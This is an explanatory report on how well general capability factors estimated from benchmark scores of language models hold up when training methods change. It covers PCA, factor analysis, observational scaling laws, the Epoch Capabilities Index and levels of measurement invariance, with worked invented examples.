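# How stable are AI capability factors when training methods change?

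## What is a capability factor, and which changes in training could disturb it?

A capability factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers estimate from many test scores to explain why those scores rise and fall together across AI models. The idea comes from the study of human intelligence. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because it helps predict how a model would do on tests it hasn't taken. For example, a developer might publish a new model's scores on ten tests, and a forecaster might want to predict its score on an eleventh, such as a test of finding security flaws in software. If earlier models that did well on the ten also did well on the eleventh, the forecaster can make a decent guess from the published scores. But the guess relies on a pattern found in earlier models, which may not hold for new ones because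 developers keep changing how they train them.

The English psychologist Charles Spearman found the same situation in schools at the start of the twentieth century. According to *High-performing teams*, an article on group intelligence, he noticed that students who excelled in one subject generally did well in others, and realised that a few grades could therefore predict the rest.

### Benchmarks and the positive manifold

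A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. To correlate two benchmarks, a researcher takes the models scored on both and checks whether those above average on one tend to be above average on the other. The correlation ranges from −1 (a perfect negative linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive linear relation).

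This calculation treats each model as one data point. A correlation of 0.8 between a maths benchmark and a coding benchmark means that models strong in maths are usually strong in coding as well. It does not show whether teaching one model more maths would improve its code. Much of the disagreement about capability factors concerns whether correlations across models can predict the effects of training a single model.

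Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests in a set correlates positively. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong one across 591 models. All the correlations among twelve tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Half of the AI benchmarks had more than 500 questions, which reduces random error, and the set included no test of spatial ability. Three of the twelve were knowledge tests that correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly the same test.

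The pattern also holds across a more varied set of benchmarks. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, an analysis of 15 benchmarks by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. These correlations are probably somewhat inflated. As Epoch AI points out, some benchmarks have scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any test. The correlations could be a lot weaker among models from a single year.

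### From correlations to a factor

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to summarize such a set of correlations. It finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that have the most variance across models. The first four columns of this table contain invented data, and PCA produces the last one.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Knowledge | Score on first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
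| A | 20 | 30 | 50 | −1.83 |
| B | 35 | 20 | 60 | −1.11 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 55 | −0.34 |
| D | 65 | 50 | 70 | 1.44 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 65 | 1.84 |

The researcher first puts the three benchmarks on a common scale, by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlations are then:

| | Maths | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coding | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
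| Knowledge | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

PCA then finds the three weights, with squares that add up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the scores vary as much as possible across models. Here the weights are 0.62 for maths, 0.57 for coding and 0.54 for knowledge. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The weighted sum has a variance of 2.54, which is 85% of the total. A second component, which contrasts knowledge with coding, accounts for 14%, and the third accounts for the remaining 2% or so.

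So a single number per model reproduces most of the table. All three weights are positive, which makes the first component a general factor: one capability factor on which every benchmark in the set loads positively. A benchmark's loading is the strength of its dependence on the factor, which in this example is just its correlation with the first component: 0.98 for maths, 0.91 for coding and 0.86 for knowledge. The numbers in the last column of the first table are the models' factor scores, their estimated positions on the factor. (Some papers print the weights and call them loadings. The weights shrink as the number of benchmarks grows, so a "loading" of 0.45 in one paper can describe as tight a link as 0.95 in another.)

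Factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, uses the equation $x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$. Model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$ is the benchmark's loading $\lambda_j$ times the model's factor score $f_i$, plus a part $e_{ij}$ specific to that benchmark. PCA in effect sets $e$ to zero (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*), so the quirks of a single benchmark, such as an awkward answer format, end up in the components.

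Test scores can reflect more than a general factor and noise. Spearman supposed that each test also measured something of its own, and a group of similar tests can share something that the general factor doesn't explain. This report counts both as specific factors. Ilić and Gignac expected their twelve tests to form four groups based on four human abilities, but that model failed. Their data instead fitted a model with a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and one smaller factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests.

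Later work with harder benchmarks also finds a dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis on 156 models and ten current benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, with loadings from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a larger collection with more missing scores, the first component accounted for only about half the variance, again with positive weights on all the benchmarks listed. That collection supplied the data for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single capability scale that Epoch AI now fits to 41 benchmarks. I wouldn't read much into the difference in variance, because the share depends heavily on which benchmarks and models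 are included and on how the analyst fills in missing scores.

### What each kind of training rewards

All of these models began with pretraining, in which a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining rewards the model for giving a high probability to the token that came next. The earliest large models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), had no other training. Everything developers do to a model after pretraining is called post-training.

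Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned text predictors into assistants, and became standard around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate good responses to example instructions. RLHF rewards responses that people prefer. Usually, a second model learns to predict those preferences and then scores the first model's output. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes instruction tuning as teaching form and RLHF as teaching taste.

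Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) came next. It rewards an answer when a program confirms that it is right, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running the model's code against tests. The developer therefore needs no learned model of human preferences, whose noise could mislead the training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for choosing RLVR. RLVR is also the main method behind reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, dates the start of their period to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview.

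Distillation and agent training have since become important too. Distillation rewards a student model for matching the output of another model, the teacher, which is usually stronger. In the version that *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes, the student writes its own text, and at each step the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token. Agent training puts the model in an environment with tools, such as a web browser or a software repository, and rewards it for finishing multi-step tasks.

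Calling these "eras" is a simplification, because developers have mostly added newer methods to the older ones rather than replacing them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete recipe from Amazon that starts with a pretrained model and runs through eight stages: instruction tuning, RLVR on reasoning and then on code, reinforcement learning on instruction following, three kinds of agent training, and finally RLHF. A forecaster can therefore infer from a model's era which methods were available to its developer, but not how much of each the developer used, and developers seldom publish that information.

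### Why a new recipe could change the correlations

The correlations describe an unusual population of models. Psychologists test people, whom no one designed to do well on the tests. Krakauer notes that language models come in sequence, each meant to improve on the last, that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers optimise them against known benchmarks. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, and that size alone explains much of how models differ. Bigger models tended to be better at nearly everything, which by itself would produce a positive manifold. But size doesn't explain all the differences. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a model's number of parameters (its adjustable internal values) correlated at only 0.54 with its score on the general factor.

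If the old correlations came largely from developers making models bigger, then a method that lifts some abilities and leaves others alone can weaken them. The invented table shows how quickly. Suppose a developer retrains model A on maths, so that its maths score goes from 20 to 80 while its other two scores stay put. The correlation between maths and knowledge drops from 0.80 to exactly zero. The first component's share of the variance falls from 85% to 62%, and the loading of maths falls from 0.98 to 0.68. A forecaster who had fitted a straight line to the original five models would see a maths score of 80 and predict 68 on knowledge. The true score is 50, at the bottom of the table. (With only five models a single change has an outsized effect; among 591 it would barely register unless many developers did the same thing.)

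Real training stages are uneven in this way. Chang and colleagues' model scored 31.1 on Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations, after the code stage and 65.8 at the end of training. Most of that gain came from the instruction-following stage. Between the end of the reasoning stage and the end of training, its score rose only from 73.5 to 75.6 on GPQA and from 88.0 to 88.3 on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition. The AIME score had little room left to rise, but the GPQA score had more. One model's history can't establish a correlation across models. Still, if developers put different amounts of effort into each stage, their models will have different capability profiles, and a single factor will describe them less well.

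A new training method could still preserve the old pattern. If it raised each ability in proportion to that ability's loading on the general factor, the retrained models would score higher on the factor and the old correlations would persist. I suspect no method does this exactly, so what matters is how large the departures are.

Forecasts can also go wrong while the correlations stay the same. If all five invented models gained 20 points in maths and nothing elsewhere, every correlation would be unchanged, because adding the same number to every model's maths score doesn't affect correlations. But the forecaster's old line would predict knowledge scores about five points too high. An old factor is safe to use on new models only if scores relate to it as they did before, in both level and pattern. Statisticians call this condition measurement invariance.

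## How do researchers turn benchmark scores into forecasts of untested abilities?

To forecast a new model's score on an untested ability, researchers summarize its existing scores as one or more numbers, then put that summary into a formula fitted to earlier models. The first studies of capability factors produced only the summary, and their results differed on how many numbers it should contain.

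### Three factors or one?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of language model tests. Most pairs of tasks correlated positively, and the mean correlation was 0.56. A factor analysis that allowed the factors to correlate produced three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance.

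| | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical task | Summarising a news article | Predicting the next token of ordinary English | Solving grade-school maths problems |
| That task's loading | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Factor's correlation with model size (log) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Factor's correlation with instruction tuning | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.44 |

The last row is an early sign that training methods matter. Instruction-tuned models tended to reason better and to predict ordinary text worse, which makes sense, because instruction tuning moves a model away from the job of predicting text. (With 29 models, the 0.23 for comprehension is indistinguishable from zero.)

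The evidence for exactly these three factors is thin. The factor model fit poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, below the minimum of 0.95 that Ilić and Gignac set. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, grouped the tasks in nearly the same way. But the reasoning factor depends heavily on OpenAI's two InstructGPT davinci models, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above the mean on it and account for almost four-fifths of the variance in reasoning scores. No other model scored more than 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. Both davinci models were very large and had gone through instruction tuning and RLHF, so the factor may partly reflect how OpenAI's training methods affected its largest models.

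A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a single dominant factor instead. They named it "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement (expertise gained in training). The two studies used different tests, models and methods, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

The choice of tests probably matters most. Four of the HELM tasks measured language modelling, and they formed a separate factor. Ilić and Gignac had no such tests, so that factor could not appear. Nine of their twelve tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects. In the earlier study, MMLU was only one of 27 tasks. Tests that share a format and a source tend to correlate.

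The two studies also used different models. Burnell and colleagues used a small set from a few laboratories, some of them instruction-tuned, ranging from 0.4 to 530 billion parameters. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 entries on Hugging Face, a public repository, in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates. Half of the remaining models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

Burnell and colleagues found that their factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51. A general factor could account for those correlations, but they didn't fit one. Ilić and Gignac built a general factor into their final model and used a smaller factor to explain what was left. When they had earlier extracted two factors without imposing that structure, the two correlated at 0.78. So "several correlated factors" and "one general factor plus a smaller one" can describe rather similar data.

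Burnell and colleagues suggested that factor scores could predict performance on untested tasks if researchers knew which abilities each task required. They didn't test this, and it is hard to tell which abilities a task requires just by looking at it. For example, their analysis grouped HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, with the comprehension tasks.

### Observational scaling laws

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaced that judgement with a regression. An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from pretraining compute within one family of models that share a recipe, such as Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B. Most families contain only three to five models, and a law fitted to one family doesn't apply to another whose developer used better data. Ruan and colleagues pooled 77 pretrained models from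 21 families. They left instruction-tuned models out of this main analysis to keep it simple.

The method has three steps.

1. **Summarise the benchmarks.** Take each model's error rates on eight standard benchmarks and run a PCA. If $B_{i,m}$ is the error of model $m$ on benchmark $i$, then

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m$$

where $S_m$ is a list of three numbers, the model's positions on the first three components, and $\gamma_i$ holds benchmark $i$'s weights on them.

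2. **Fit the link.** Take the earlier models that have also done the target task, and let $E_m$ be their error on it, between 0 and 1. Then estimate $\beta$ and $\alpha$ in

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Performance changes slowly near its floor and ceiling and quickly in between.

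3. **Predict.** Compute $S$ for the new model from its eight benchmark scores and put it into the fitted formula.

In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, the first component was a weighted average of all eight benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variance, so it's a general factor. The second emphasised maths and coding, the third mainly coding, and together the three explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues did not divide each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation, so benchmarks with widely spread scores counted for more. This makes the percentages hard to compare with those from standardised scores.

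A further equation connects the components to compute:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$C_m$ is the model's pretraining compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into capability. Within families, the first component followed this line closely, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) above 0.9. A forecast doesn't need this equation, so the method works for models like GPT-4 whose compute is secret. Under the equation, a better training recipe can give a model more capability for the same compute, but it isn't supposed to change how capability translates into scores.

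Researchers can rewrite the fitted link as weights on the original benchmarks. The table gives these weights for AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the weighted sum plus the constant is approximately $\sigma^{-1}$ of the predicted accuracy.

| Benchmark | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 2.63 | 3.36 |
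| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | −0.42 | 2.28 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| ARC-C (commonsense reasoning) | 0.82 | −0.31 |
| Winogrande (commonsense reasoning) | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning) | 0.32 | −0.55 |
| Constant | −6.37 | −5.06 |

HumanEval has the largest weight in both columns. If a model's predicted AgentBench score is 30%, ten more points on HumanEval raise the prediction to about 36%. Both collections are meant to measure general agent ability, but the knowledge exam matters a lot for predicting one and hardly at all for the other, so a forecaster has to choose which test of agent ability to predict.

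### How the formulas did on models they hadn't seen

Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to weak models and tested them on strong ones. The 47 models with no more pretraining compute than Llama-2 7B formed the training set, and the other 30 formed the test set. They began with four tasks earlier researchers had called "emergent" because performance seemed to jump from chance to high accuracy: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The formulas predicted the stronger models' performance accurately, and much better than predictions based on compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by cutting the training set's compute limit to a quarter and dropping GSM8K from the predictors.

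When Ruan and colleagues moved the cutoff between weak and strong models, three components still gave much lower overall error than compute or model size in seven of eight set-ups on these tasks. Of the numbers of components they tried, three gave the most reliable forecasts overall. The smaller components therefore carry information that a forecaster needs, even though the first explains most of the variance. On one further task, transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the strong models did not quite follow the predicted curve. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the standard benchmarks don't cover the skills this task needs.

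The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit the formulas. The forecasts for the emergent tasks were accurate. Those for GSM8K with plain prompting were somewhat inaccurate, but still better than forecasts from compute. This is good evidence that the links between benchmark scores and the forecast abilities remained stable through several months of changes in pretraining data and scale. The test didn't cover post-training, because the 20 new models, like the earlier ones, had only been pretrained.

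There is much less evidence for post-trained models. Ruan and colleagues repeated the PCA on 27 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found components that resembled the earlier ones, with the first three explaining 98.6% of the variance. They then held out the best tenth of the models on each agent benchmark and predicted their scores from the rest. The formulas accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard, from models that scored at least ten points lower. This shows extrapolation, but a tenth of 27 models is only two or three data points. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

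Some differences between training recipes did appear. The Phi models, which Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text, were unusually capable for their compute. They also benefited from chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its working) at much lower compute than other families, but then improved more slowly as compute grew. DeepSeek's coding models showed a similar pattern. The equations allow for higher capability at the same compute. The component-based formula also captured Phi's scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where a compute-based formula failed.

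None of these tests included a reasoning model. The last check used models available by 1 September 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September. Ruan and colleagues said future work should examine fine-tuning and the use of more computation when answering.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The PCA method works best when nearly every model has a score on every benchmark. Over several years that becomes impossible, because old tests are too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such incomplete data. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The paper's dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

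They gave each model a single capability $C_m$, and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The formula gives an expected score of 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and its slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability. It comes from item response theory, which lets exam boards compare students who sat different papers, but here a whole benchmark is treated as a single exam question.

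A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. This is possible because different models have taken some of the same benchmarks. If model A took tests 1 and 2 and model B took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 put both models and all three tests on one scale. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of the benchmark WinoGrande at 0 and its slope at 1.

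According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the published index now uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A new model needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to receive an ECI score.

Suppose a new model's scores give it an ECI of 150, and a forecaster wants its score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so the expected score is:

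$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.21\,(150-145.4)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.966}} \approx 0.72$$

The same calculation for other values, and for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks with the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, gives:

| ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

An error in the ECI therefore affects some forecasts much more than others. If the true value is 145 and the forecaster uses 150, the ARC-AGI forecast is 24 points too high, while the WeirdML forecast is only 10 points too high.

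Ho and colleagues also linked their capability scale to a measure outside their benchmark collection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon for a random 60% of the models, and it predicted the rest with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Using GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, so pooling the benchmarks improved the predictions. But a random split puts old and new models in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for the next generation.

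### Where the index missed

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predicted and actual scores agreed with an average $R^2$ of 0.81. For all benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average was 0.71. Across the whole dataset, Ho and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about ten percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but often not to rank two leading models on a particular test.

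Some of the formula's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. A single number can't represent such a difference, and Epoch AI's PCA of mostly the same data found a second component reflecting a similar difference. Epoch AI now publishes separate scales for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field.

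A 2025 snapshot of the scores from Epoch AI shows how far apart two models with the same ECI can be:

| Model | ECI | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B (March 2023) | 104.4 | GSM8K | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B (September 2024) | 104.2 | GSM8K | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, without extended reasoning | 138.6 | OTIS Mock AIME | 40% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning setting | 138.6 | OTIS Mock AIME | 64% |
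| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025 preview) | 138.6 | OTIS Mock AIME | 73% |

These cases are hand-picked but relevant. GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of a maths competition) both test maths, and in both comparisons the models differ in their training or in how much they reasoned before answering. With a long reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 40% to 69% on OTIS Mock AIME, while its ECI rose by only two points, to 140.6.

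Scores on a new benchmark are also hard to forecast when most models score near zero on it, because almost any high difficulty estimate fits the data. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, which would make forecasts of the next models' scores too low.

Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast of how fast capability itself would grow. They drew a straight line through the models that had set records up to September 2024 and extended it for a year. Later models came out slightly above the line, and every one that set a new record was a reasoning model. They had chosen the cutoff as a worst case, just before reasoning models appeared. When they instead estimated from the data when growth changed speed, they got April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. That is five months before o1-preview, so reasoning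 models may not fully explain the acceleration. The date is uncertain, though, because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

That miss concerns the trend over time and doesn't affect the link between capability and scores. Even if models gained capability twice as fast as expected, a model with an ECI of 150 could still score 72% on ARC-AGI.

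### The assumption behind both methods

Both methods forecast abilities that are untested only in the new model. Some earlier models must have taken the target test, and some of those must have done better than chance on it. When Ruan and colleagues tried their method on a harder set of benchmarks, they left out two on which existing models had scored barely above chance.

The forecaster then assumes that the relation fitted to those older models holds for the next one. In the observational scaling laws, the training recipe can affect $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, which determine how much capability a family gets from its compute, but $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every family. In the ECI, a benchmark's difficulty and slope are the same for every model, however it was trained. A new training method can raise capability however quickly without making the forecasts less accurate,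 as long as scores on the target test keep the same relation to scores on the other tests.

Some forecasts are more sensitive than others to changes in the factors. The formula that Ruan and colleagues fitted for three-digit subtraction gives the third component a weight of about 40 and the first a weight of about 6, although the third accounts for only a small part of the variance. A modest change in how coding scores relate to other benchmark scores could therefore change that forecast substantially.

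Forecasts based on the ECI can go wrong in a simpler way, because a gain in one ability can raise the predicted score for another. Suppose a developer trains a model only on maths, and its better maths scores lift its ECI from 140 to 145. The curve for ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, then predicts a rise from 25% to 48%, whether or not the model has become any better at puzzles.

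## What must stay the same for an old factor structure to describe new models?

An old factor structure describes new models if two models with the same underlying abilities can expect the same scores, whichever era's methods their developers used. To check this, researchers write the same equation for each training era and compare its terms:

$$x_{ij} = \nu_{jg} + \lambda_{jg} f_i + e_{ij}$$

This is the factor-analysis equation from the first section with an intercept $\nu_{jg}$, the expected score of a model at zero on the factor, and a loading that can differ by training era $g$. The loading is now the rise in the score for each unit of the factor, and statisticians call $e_{ij}$ the residual. (The earlier version needed no intercept because it described standardised scores, which average zero. With several factors, each has its own loading.)

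Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, used a general definition of measurement invariance, under which scores have the same distribution in every group at any given position on the factors, or $F(x \mid f, g) = F(x \mid f)$. The groups can still differ in ability, so new models may all sit far above the old ones on the factor without violating invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the definition to language models, mainly to ask whether tests built for people measure the same traits in AI. They argue that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between the groups.

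### The four levels of invariance

*A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature* (Vandenberg and Lance, 2000) calls invariance a "logical prerequisite" for comparing groups. Researchers usually test it one level at a time, and each level adds a requirement to the one before. The first two columns below follow *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), and the third applies the levels to forecasts about AI.

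| Level | What must match across eras | What goes wrong if only this requirement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and which benchmarks load on each | Every forecast, because the old factor may not correspond to any one ability in the new models |
| Metric | The loadings | Forecasts of how far apart two new models will be on an untested skill |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Forecasts of the level a new model will reach, and of its gain over older models |
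| Strict | The variances of the residuals | The margin of error around a forecast |

Suppose an untested skill had a loading of 0.8 among older models but has a loading of only 0.4 among new ones, which is a metric failure. If two new models are one unit apart on the factor, the forecaster will expect a gap of 0.8 on the skill and find a gap of 0.4. If only the skill's intercept has changed, the forecaster will get the new models' ranking and the gaps between them right, but the forecasts will all be too high or all be too low, by the same amount.

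Leitgöb and colleagues note that most studies skip the strict level, because it has no direct effect on comparisons of averages or associations. It matters more for predicting whether a model will pass a threshold, such as a score that would trigger extra safety measures. If the threshold is one unit above the forecast and the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, the chance of passing is about 5%. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the chance is about 20%.

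Both forecasting methods in the previous section assume scalar invariance because they apply one fitted formula to every model. In the ECI formula, for example, the slope $\alpha_b$ corresponds to the loading and $-\alpha_b D_b$ to the intercept.

No invariance test can fully check that assumption for the skill a forecaster wants to predict, because the test needs scores from both old and new models, and the new models haven't been tested on that skill. If ten familiar benchmarks pass, it is more plausible that an eleventh would too, especially if it resembles them, but this is still an inference.

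### Unchanged correlations and a wrong forecast

The equation has different consequences for average scores and for covariances, which are correlations before standardisation:

$$\mu_{jg} = \nu_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\alpha_g \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Cov}_g(x_j, x_k) = \lambda_{jg}\,\lambda_{kg}\,\psi_g$$

Here $\mu_{jg}$ is the average score on benchmark $j$ in era $g$, and $\alpha_g$ and $\psi_g$ are the factor's average and variance in that era. The intercept appears only in the first equation, so all five invented models could gain 20 points in maths without changing any correlation. Meredith therefore concluded that a proper test must model averages as well as covariances.

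A forecast can go wrong even when the correlations between benchmarks stay the same. In a hypothetical example, five benchmarks each load 0.9 on the general factor, and an untested skill loads 0.8. The factor and every test are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the old era. A new training method then raises scores on two of the benchmarks by 2 of these standard deviations and changes nothing else. Within each era, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.81 and the first component accounts for 85% of the variance, so someone who compared only the correlations would find a perfectly stable structure.

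The forecaster now estimates how much the general factor has risen. The simplest estimate is the equal-weight average of the five changes, $(2+2+0+0+0)/5 = 0.8$. The usual regression estimate takes account of the loadings and the residual variances $\theta_j$, which are $1-0.9^2 = 0.19$ here:

$$\hat f = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j x_j/\theta_j}{1+\sum_j \lambda_j^2/\theta_j}$$

This gives each benchmark a weight of 0.212, so the inferred factor rises by $0.212 \times 4 \approx 0.85$. The forecast for the untested skill then rises by $0.8 \times 0.85 \approx 0.68$, although the skill hasn't improved.

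| | Actual change | Change if the factor had really risen by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two lifted benchmarks | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 0.76 |
| Untested skill | 0 | 0.68 |

A careful forecaster would notice the problem here because the five changes don't resemble the effect of a general improvement. But if the new training had raised all five benchmarks by 0.9, the scores would have matched a one-unit rise in the factor exactly, and no analysis of those five benchmarks could have distinguished the two. Even the original numbers could instead mean that the factor rose by 2.2 and three benchmarks scored lower than their old relation to the factor would predict. To choose between these explanations, an analyst must assume that most benchmarks kept their old relation to the factor, or know something about what the developers trained on.

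Ordinary benchmark averages have the same weakness. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a plain average over questions, a ten-point gain in law raises the score nearly six times as much as the same gain in chemistry, though nobody has shown that law is a better guide to general ability.

Pooling the two eras creates another problem. If half the models in the example come from each era, the correlation between the two lifted benchmarks rises to 0.91, and their correlations with the other three fall to 0.57. The second component's share of the variance grows from 4% to 16%. This component reflects only which era a model came from, but an analyst might mistake it for a new ability.

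Meredith found a similar problem in data on 86 women and 71 men who had taken twelve cognitive tests in their fifties. The same three factors, with the same loadings, fit both sexes, but only if the model allowed average scores on some tests to differ by sex in ways the factors didn't explain. One was a test of general information, where Meredith attributed the difference to the men's higher level of education. Similarly, a difference in how AI models are trained can affect scores on one test directly, rather than through a general factor. When Meredith pooled the sexes, adding a fourth factor improved the fit, but that factor was hard to interpret without knowing that it represented sex differences.

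### What can make a structure look more or less stable than it is

Researchers seldom have two clean samples of models that took the same tests. The data they do have can exaggerate stability or exaggerate change.

**A shared time trend** usually exaggerates stability. The gap between old and new models inflates correlations, as the first section noted, and can also hide changes among the newest models. In Krakauer's data on 19 models, release date alone accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in benchmark scores. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from each of five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The trend therefore inflated the general factor but didn't create all of it. This correction may go too far, because if general ability itself rose steadily,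 subtracting the trend also removes some of the variation the factor is supposed to capture.

**Range restriction** can make a factor structure seem to change more than it has. Suppose the standard deviation of the general factor is half as large among a new era's models as among the old era's, while every loading, intercept and residual variance stays the same. In the five-benchmark example, the correlations then fall from 0.81 to 0.52, and the first component's share falls from 85% to 61%. If the analyst standardises the scores within each era, as most papers do, the loadings also appear to fall, from 0.90 to 0.72. A fall in the first component's share between eras is therefore weak evidence of a new structure unless the analyst also compares unstandardised loadings.

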